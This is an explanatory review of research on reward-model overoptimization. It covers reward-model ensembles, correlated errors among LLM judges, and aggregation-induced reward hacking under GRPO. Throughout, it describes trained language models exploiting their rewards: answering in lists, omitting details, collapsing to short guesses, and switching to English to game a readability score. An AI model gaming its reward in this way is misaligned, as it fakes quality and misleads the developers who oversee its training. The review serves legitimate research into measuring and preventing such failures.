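The paper proves a similar result for selection, which means keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to that of unselected responses as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

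Averaging the scores of an ensemble gives only partial protection against heavy-tailed errors. When a sum of such errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If each model's error exceeds a large x with probability of about 1/x³, the mean error of five independent models exceeds x with probability of about 5/(5x)³, which is 1/25 of the probability for one model. Extreme errors become rarer, but their probability still falls only as 1/x³, so a large enough search still finds them. Taking the lowest of the five scores works much better, since all five errors would have to be extreme at once. If the models share the extreme error, neither averaging nor taking the lowest score helps.

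The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by looking at scores, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find worse cases, but on this evidence heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimization.

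The researchers instead attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to a dependence between error and quality, which can cause a decline even if errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error, and that this error is large but averages zero. The very highest scores then belong almost entirely to middling responses that the model overrates, so further search keeps selecting those responses.

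### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The main evidence on shared errors comes from *Helping or Herding?*, in which researchers at Google pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times for each task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

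The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that the source article supports. For the news summaries, the reward models learned from labels of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, they picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in how they scored responses that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than an unselected summary. That gain was 89% as large when measured by other models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when measured by models from different pretraining runs. Checking against a second fine-tuning run therefore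 revealed about half as much error as checking against a second pretraining run.

Reinforcement learning widened these differences. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers drew five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models came from different pretraining runs. The language model was probably exploiting errors specific to the reward model that trained it. Part of the fall may instead have occurred because summaries that become more alike in quality are harder to rank consistently.

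The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. In some, each member came from a different pretraining run, while in others the members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They used each ensemble's mean score to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, then compared the picks with the unoptimized language model's output, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The picks won on 90% of prompts for separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% for single models. Separate pretraining therefore removed about a third of a single model's losses, and varying only the fine-tuning seed removed about a seventh.

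These gains are real, but a single larger model can achieve similar results with fewer total parameters. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each won 85.0% of the time, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model. On helpful dialogue, the five smaller models did slightly better, 79.2% to 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning moves a language model much further than best-of-n does, and here the ensembles made more difference. The table gives the larger T5 model's average score for dialogue responses after training with 220-million-parameter reward models, using the mean for the ensembles:

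| Strength of KL penalty (λ) | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens, scores rise and then fall in every column. With ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, the fall comes later and is much smaller, and when those reward models were larger, there was no fall by this measure. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed gave less protection than in the earlier Pythia experiment, where the labels came from a gold model rather than from people, as they did for the two preference tasks here.

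### Failures that no ensemble prevented

The researchers also read the outputs to find ways that training had moved the language models far from both their starting point and the preference data. They found five and tracked each one for an ensemble of separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models and for its individual members.

In dialogue, the language models began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected ones. After training, about half of the outputs were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. The other two members apparently rewarded lists less, but the average followed the majority, so an error can survive averaging even if some members don't share it.

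Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, but training increased both far beyond anything in the data.

Training for factual accuracy instead made news summaries shorter and led them to omit numbers, since a summary that makes few specific claims has few to get wrong. On this task, ensembles did little better than single models, whether or not their members were pretrained separately. The researchers suspect that leaving out details was a simple enough strategy for every model to reward it.

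They attribute these failures to reward models extrapolating in the same way. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, where small differences in training matter. Far from that data, they may all continue the same trend, and optimization moves the language model in that direction.

Gao and colleagues' example of answer length, with invented numbers added, shows how reward models can agree and still be badly wrong. Suppose that an answer of x hundred words has quality x − x²/20, which peaks at 1,000 words and returns to zero at 2,000. If all the training answers are shorter than 300 words, a straight line with a slope of 0.85 fits them to within about 0.1. Five reward models might learn slopes between 0.80 and 0.90. At 300 words, their scores differ by up to 0.3, which is more than the error of the fitted line.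 At 2,000 words, the answer's quality is zero but their scores range from about 16 to 18, so even the lowest is far too high. The error has grown to about 17, while the disagreement has grown only to 2.

Unlike in the 16-candidate example, shared error here grows as optimization continues, and quality starts to fall because the trend that all the models learned no longer holds.

The researchers showed that the outputs moved far from the preference data, but they did not ask people whether the longer summaries or the lists were worse. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web text, so the study provides little evidence about how many of these habits models from different developers would share. The ensemble was about as prone to these failures as its members were and scored better overall, so the failures do not show that ensembles did more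 harm than single models.

The scores depend on the evaluator. The larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models it was evaluating, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those data, to compare outputs. These comparisons showed more damage from reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. The T5 evaluator had evidently missed some of it because it shared the reward models' errors. Ensembles still beat single models in the PaLM 2 comparisons. With best-of-n, the advantage of separate pretraining over fine-tuning seeds was significant for Reddit summaries but not for dialogue.

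### What a second reward model can reveal

Two studies from 2022 had already pointed to the problem. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one half's reward model and checked the results with the other's. The two reward models' scores always agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the one not used for optimization giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust.

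The researchers cautioned that the test was not conclusive, because both reward models might fail in the same way. The gap between their scores measures only the error they don't share. In the 16-candidate example with ρ = 0.4, the response selected by one model has an error of 1.25, of which a second model shares 0.50. The second model therefore scores it 0.75 lower, which reveals 60% of the overstatement. If five models make the selection together, a sixth scores the winner only 0.17 lower than they do, which reveals 23% of the overstatement. Checking with another similar model is less informative after an ensemble has removed most of the separate error.

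One comparison in the Anthropic study is a good candidate for an error that such a check would miss. The question was how US presidential elections work. One response was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a confident explanation that the researchers had written with mistakes in it, such as a total of 270 electors instead of 538. Their reward models scored the confident explanation much higher. All three of the 52-billion-parameter model's confident mistakes on that set of comparisons were of this type. The researchers suspect the cause is that human-written text was too unlike the model-generated responses in the training data.

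*Helping or Herding?* adds that the reward models for the two halves started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between them probably understates the exploitation.

Gleave and Irving (2022) suggested in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that shared pretraining is a weakness of ensembles. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network to judge summaries, giving each a different random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. If the models disagree where they are likely to be wrong, a developer can save money by having people label only the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. Gleave and Irving used their ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons, but models trained on these were no more accurate than models trained on a random selection.

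To find out why, they trained another reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and measured the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and disagreement among the ensemble's members was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models.

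Gleave and Irving did not test that suggestion, and their results improved with more ensemble members, which suggests that part of the problem was a noisy estimate of disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* later varied the pretraining and found the extra diversity they had expected, but also found failures that the diversity did not prevent.

### Larger and newer reward models

The largest reward models in the T5 ensembles had 3 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems. Within that study, the benefit of separate pretraining did not change consistently with size. When models from other pretraining runs scored the same Reddit summaries, 20% of the selecting model's gain disappeared at the smallest size, 26% at the middle size and 24% at the largest. With models from the same run, 6%, 8% and 11% disappeared, so fine-tuning seeds may add somewhat more variety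 in larger models. This would fit with *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where combining reward models helped more at the larger of two sizes, though both were tiny.

More recent evidence confirms that pretraining has a lasting effect on reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 10 leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to give higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

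The difference could have come from the preference data, so the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. Narrowing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained different from both even after 100,000.

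Such a question has no correct answer, so these different leanings are not demonstrated errors. Christian and colleagues also didn't optimize a language model against an ensemble. Still, if reward models built on Llama all lean one way, changing the fine-tuning seed is unlikely to remove the lean, and averaging those models will preserve it. An ensemble that mixes Llama and Gemma would average out some of it. Its members also differ more than those of the T5 ensembles did, since Llama and Gemma have different developers, architectures and pretraining data.

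*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a second inherited bias, in which reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. If a developer builds the language model and every ensemble member from the same base, all the members may therefore share a small bias toward the outputs they judge during training.

More preference data weakens such inherited leanings, but it doesn't necessarily make an ensemble's errors independent. As reward models built on different base models learn more from the same raters, they may also share more of the raters' mistakes.

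Some findings about modern ensembles conflict with the advice to diversify pretraining. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles of small heads and of LoRA adapters, on Qwen3 models. The methods that keep the underlying network fixed worked much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Starting from such a network is sensible for accuracy, but if every ensemble member starts from the same one, they can all inherit its mistakes, and a benchmark of held-out comparisons may not reveal them. The study did not test the ensembles under reinforcement learning. It also found diminishing returns from larger models, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence, so size alone doesn't seem to make an ensemble better at detecting its own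 errors.

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) replicated the earlier ensemble studies with much simpler models, training sets of 10 small predictors that took a language model's internal representation of each response as input. Averaging the 10 again reduced overoptimization, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. This suggests that averaging removes errors that wrong labels cause in individual predictors, but not errors caused by what the shared representation misses.

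Improvement is also hard to verify when the evaluator is another language model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained language models against judges built on Qwen3 and checked the results with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Training against judges that did not reason before scoring led to severe reward hacking, so the problem persists with newer models. When the judges did reason first, the stronger judge's scores kept rising along with theirs, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers take this as a sign that the language models had discovered effective strategies for earning high rewards. The stronger judge's scores would rise whether those strategies were better ways of answering or ways of writing that both judges overrate.

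## The case that combining rewards causes failure even when each reward is sound

A composite reward can go wrong even if every component is accurate. Suppose a math answer earns one point each for being correct, following the required format and staying under a length limit. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns two points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns one. Each component scored both answers correctly, but the total ranks the wrong answer higher. More accurate reward models would not fix this, because the error comes from adding the scores together.

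On this third view, a composite reward can be exploitable even if its components share no errors, as long as one component is easier to earn than the others.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 10,000 math problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Simple rules computed the rewards, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By step 40, the format and length rewards together averaged 1.88 out of 2, and the responses had become much shorter.

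The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its total reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The formula uses only the total, so it doesn't distinguish between a response that is only correct, one that is only well formatted and one that is only short. Yuan and colleagues call this profile aliasing.

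Almost any response can be short and well formatted, so the model learns those traits first and then has trouble learning to be correct. Soon most of its responses are short, and few are correct. If all eight responses in a group are short, well formatted and wrong, they all score 2, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. At 9% accuracy, nearly half of all groups would contain no correct answer even if every problem were equally hard.

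The researchers' remedy is to change the weights during training. For each reward they multiply three factors, which are larger when its average is below that of the other rewards, when its scores are volatile, and when it has recently stopped improving. They then rescale the products so that the weights average 1. The table shows results on three sets of competition problems, on a scale of 0 to 100:

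| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The last column shows that the model trained with fixed weights did better than the model with adaptive weights on the equally weighted score it was trained to maximize. This complicates the researchers' account, which describes the fixed-weight model as trapped, unable to reach a better balance of the three rewards. The problem seems to lie more in the score, which didn't express what the developers wanted, than in the optimization. A developer who cared about short answers as much as correct ones would be mostly satisfied with the fixed-weight model. Correctness and brevity also conflict, because hard problems need long reasoning.

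A second task gives better evidence of a trap. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions with citations, using one reward for correctness and another for citation quality. With equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.4 on correctness and 81.0 on citations. With adaptive weights it scored 65.7 and 85.4, so training with equal weights had missed an achievable model that was better on both measures. But most of the gain came from one of two question sets, and on that set Qwen3-4B's correctness rose only from 18.0 to 23.5.

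Equal weights can raise accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on the math problems rose from 8.5 to 15.9 with equal weights and to 18.6 with adaptive ones.

### A theorem about rules that treat rewards alike

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions a shortcut always wins. Their model has one prompt, three possible actions and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary one for brevity. The first action earns nothing. The second is the shortcut, which always earns the auxiliary reward and, with probability η, the primary one too. The third is a genuine attempt at the task, which earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it still earns the primary reward with probability ρ.

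With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the probabilities are:

| | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Genuine attempt | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The genuine attempt succeeds at the task 91% of the time and the shortcut 10% of the time, but the shortcut has the higher average sum.

The theorem covers any symmetric combining rule, meaning one where swapping the two rewards doesn't change the total. The rule must also give more for earning one reward than for earning none, and at least as much for earning both as for earning one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores the randomness of sampling.

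The main idea is to match up the outcomes of the two actions. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards, and their scores are equal. Otherwise the shortcut earns one reward for certain, while the genuine attempt earns one only with probability ρ. A symmetric rule gives the same credit for either reward, so the shortcut's average lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one reward − credit for none)

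which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 in the example. With the rest of the group held fixed, a response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. The shortcut therefore has the higher expected advantage at every stage of training. The remainder of the proof shows that this eventually decides the outcome, even though the genuine attempt may gain ground at first.

Li and colleagues calculated such a case, starting with probabilities of 50% for the useless action, 5% for the shortcut and 45% for the genuine attempt. The genuine attempt became more likely at first as the useless action died out, but the shortcut then took over and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates. If true quality is defined as 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary reward, it rose and then fell toward 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the genuine attempt. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and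 fall for overoptimization, but here it occurred without an error in either reward.

The shortcut has the higher average score, so a training method that maximizes the average score ought to find it. The theorem also shows that neither a good starting point nor a cleverer symmetric formula prevents this when the auxiliary reward can be earned more reliably than the other. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developer values. If true quality weights the two rewards equally, the shortcut is the right choice.

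### Crediting the auxiliary reward only after the primary one

Li and colleagues' remedy is to pay for brevity only when the answer is correct. Writing P for the primary reward and A for the auxiliary one, the combined reward is

P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example above, the shortcut now averages 0.10 and the genuine attempt about 0.51. The researchers prove that training then selects the genuine attempt from any starting point and for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

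They tested this on hard math problems with Qwen3-4B, using a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens. The measure is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| Brevity only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

When trained on the plain sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the model stopped reasoning and filled a short answer template with a guess. Gating the brevity reward lowered pass@4 by about 5 points compared with training on correctness alone, and shortened the responses by 44%.

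The size of the collapse partly reflects the setup. Responses could not exceed 512 tokens, and the untrained model's averaged 497, so meeting the 200-token target meant cutting the average length by more than half. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, a 4,096-token limit and a 512-token target, summing the rewards did less damage. Accuracy swung widely during training but ended at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.663 with gating.

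The programming results are harder to attribute to a tight limit. Qwen3-4B had to write programs that passed tests, with an extra reward for running in under 60 milliseconds. Although rewarding speed is reasonable, training on the sum of the two rewards lowered the model's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350. Training with gating raised it to 0.595, about the same as training on the tests alone.

Gating requires deciding which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the model least per token. The method picked correctness every time. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward, and that the method doesn't suit tasks with several equally important objectives. Helpfulness and harmlessness might be such a pair.

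### Normalizing each reward separately

An alternative explanation is that the rewards have different scales. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when GRPO adds uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. Developers can therefore combine off-the-shelf reward models without rescaling them by hand.

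In one test, the researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote some answers in English, one of which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the MO-GRPO model's.

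The Japanese readability score is faulty because it gives English text nearly full marks, so this is not a clean case of sound rewards failing in combination. When the researchers repaired the same fault in a Chinese version of the task by penalizing text in other languages, the share of non-Chinese outputs under GRPO fell from 68.7% to 1.2%. GRPO's win rate was then 71.5%, close to the 74.0% for MO-GRPO, so repairing the faulty reward helped about as much as rebalancing the sum of rewards.

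*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward in the same way, but its reason is that GRPO discards information. In a group of two responses scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 if the totals are 0 and 1. It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response has earned both rewards instead of just one. GDPO assigns −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

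Liu and colleagues report that GDPO generally did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and for staying within a 4,000-token limit. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore shortened the answers while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

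Their own results also show the limits of normalization. Under both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. To prevent this, they too gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

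In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum on the brevity task, with a pass@4 of 0.217. With the speed reward it reached 0.372, still below the untrained model. They explain that normalization gives the rewards equal weight, so training still favors the easier one. For example, if all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong, their correctness scores are identical and contribute nothing to the advantages, so the entire update comes from brevity.

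The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In the researchers' calculations for ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO converged to the shortcut when η was below about 0.18, but above that the result depended on the starting point. They did not test GDPO, but its extra step multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it can't restore a missing correctness signal.

Yuan and colleagues got more encouraging results with GDPO. On their math problems, equal weights gave an average accuracy of 52.5 with GDPO, compared with 37.5 with GRPO, and adding adaptive weights raised it to 57.2. The two studies probably got different results because the shortcut was easier in one than in the other. Normalization seems to be enough for a mild length reward in a 3,000-token budget, but not for one that the model can earn with a nine-token guess.

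### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

A developer who cares most about correctness can give it more weight. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, which raised accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9, still well below the untrained model. But this was a weak test of weighting, because a wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns 1.5 points, the same as a correct answer that is neither. Any accuracy weight above 1.5 would have ranked the correct answer higher.

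Li and colleagues tested a more lopsided weighting, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward, in four experiments with two sizes of Qwen3. It failed in three of them. Two of the four experiments used a deliberately bad auxiliary reward, for giving a negative number as the answer, so they provide little evidence about sound rewards. The other two used the brevity reward, and the weighting failed at both model sizes.

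Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, lowering the weight on brevity doesn't change the advantages when every response to a prompt is wrong. Suppose all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 1, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and each short response has an advantage of 1.73. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are two 0.1s and six 0s, but the standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so the advantage is still 1.73.

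In the two-reward model, the largest safe auxiliary weight therefore depends on how hard the task is. With η = 0 and ρ = 0.7, it is 88% of the primary weight. With ρ = 0.5, it is 52% or 29%, depending on the starting probabilities. With ρ = 0.3, it is 21% from one starting point, but from the other, even 0.1% was too much. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

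This objection applies to GRPO more than to weighted sums in general. Without the division, the genuine attempt wins whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be safe on any prompt where ρ exceeds 0.11. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but in their main comparisons Li and colleagues test it only with equal weights, not with a smaller auxiliary weight.

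Yuan and colleagues' results with PPO also suggest that the training method matters. With equal weights, PPO lowered accuracy only slightly, from 55.9 to 54.3. But it also improved format much less than GRPO did, so it may simply have optimized the reward less.

### What carries over to learned reward models

Most of the rewards in these experiments are rules that check an answer, a word count or a running time. A learned reward model gives graded scores that rarely tie, so the exact cancellation in the eight-response example is less likely. Learned scores for different qualities also tend to rise and fall together, so a response is less likely to score very well on one and badly on the rest.

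The results of Yuan and colleagues' third task fit this expectation. They trained models on the helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores of ArmoRM, a learned reward model that rates several qualities at once. Adaptive weights beat equal weights by only about half a point out of 100 on the average score. They attribute the small gain partly to the high correlation between the three scores. They also used ArmoRM for the final evaluation, so this test could not reveal a response style that all three scores overrate.

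Differences in scale do matter for learned reward models. Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that favors long responses with a rule that rewards staying close to a reference length. When they trained Qwen with GRPO, its score from the learned model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, but its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The length rule was meant to correct the learned model's bias but had too little influence. With MO-GRPO, the length score was 0.44, but the learned model's score was 5.51, no better than before training.

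The most direct evidence on training with several learned reward models comes from image generation. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on four at once. ICT and HP each predicted human preferences between images with about 88% accuracy, HPS with 73% and CLIP with 60%. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared new images with examples of the damage that each reward model tends to cause.

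By step 200 the images had oversaturated colors and vertical stripes, which are typical of HPS, so the researchers removed HPS and returned to an earlier checkpoint. At step 600 they removed CLIP because of pixelated textures. Training on ICT and HP then continued to step 800 without visible damage. The run used the researchers' own method, which aims for combinations of scores that the model has already achieved on the same prompt, rather than maximizing a sum of the scores. Even so, including other reward models did not prevent the weak ones from being exploited.

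The researchers also trained on ordinary weighted sums of the four scores, and changing the weights made little difference. Across four sets of weights, the trained model's images scored higher than the original model's on 80 to 86% of prompts by HPS, but on only 44 to 47% by CLIP. Human judges preferred images from the researchers' full method, which includes removing the weak reward models, to images from training on one of the weighted sums 80% of the time.

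Accuracy doesn't fully explain which reward model fails first, since CLIP was the least accurate but failed later than HPS. The accuracy ranking may also favor ICT and HP, the two models that didn't fail, because both models and one of the two datasets used to measure accuracy come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Some of the disagreement between rewards may reflect a real conflict between the qualities they measure. Training on CLIP alone, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered the HP score by 4.4%. That could mean that HP detected damage, or that closer matches to the prompt are sometimes less attractive.

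Unlike the math rewards, HPS and CLIP were not sound, so the failure came from weak reward models, and the stronger ones did not prevent it. The failure also suggests a risk in using adaptive weights with learned reward models. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to a reward whose scores are low and volatile, which makes sense when the reward is an exact check of correctness. But if the scores are volatile because the reward model is unreliable, the same rule would train the language model harder on the reward model's mistakes.

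## How strongly evaluators' errors are correlated

The arguments for and against ensembles rest on different guesses about ρ, the average correlation between two models' errors. In the earlier best-of-16 example, five reward models cut overstatement by 75% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is 0.4, and 12% if it is 0.8. Most measurements of ρ come from language model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to grade answers, and few come from reward models.

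### Nine judges, about two votes

The most thorough measurement is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. Kohli then correlated the errors of each pair of judges across the items.

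On the main dataset the correlations averaged 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The equivalent numbers for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the main dataset's 1,000 items, and the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

To measure how much correlated errors lower a panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates but voted independently. Their majority vote would have been right 94% of the time on the main dataset, while the real panel was right 72% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points. On the other two datasets, the gap was 14 and 7.6 points. The panel did no better than its best judge, which scored 71.8% on the main dataset and beat the panel on the other two. However, a developer without the correct answers would not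 know which judge was best.

Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses to a prompt. That task is closer to what a reward model does. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, leaving 1.99 effective votes. Rewording the prompt for the main task made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

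Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Two other studies report similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations on labels for e-commerce products, and some of these configurations used the same model family with different prompts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured errors in answering questions rather than in judging answers, using 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effective numbers for Chen's models come from applying the same formula to the correlations the paper reports.

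| Panel | Mean error correlation | Same family | Different families | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges, main dataset | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed questions | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Chen, 15 models, harder questions | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.4 |

A low effective number doesn't make a panel useless. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

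### Shared difficulty

Judges could make the same mistakes because some items are harder than others. To test this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This preserves each judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but removes any other reason for two judges to fail on the same item. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the original figure.

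Difficulty measured in this way explained 6.8% of the 22-point gap in accuracy. Sorting the items into ten groups raised that to 13.5%, and on the other datasets the explained portion was at most about a third. Disagreement among people is an imperfect measure of difficulty for language models. But items that are easy for people and hard for every judge lead to the kind of shared error that worries skeptics of ensembles.

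A more serious objection is that the reference labels may be wrong. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these errors may be defensible readings that were marked wrong for every judge. When Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges rose to 2.67, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. Ambiguous items therefore account for some of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

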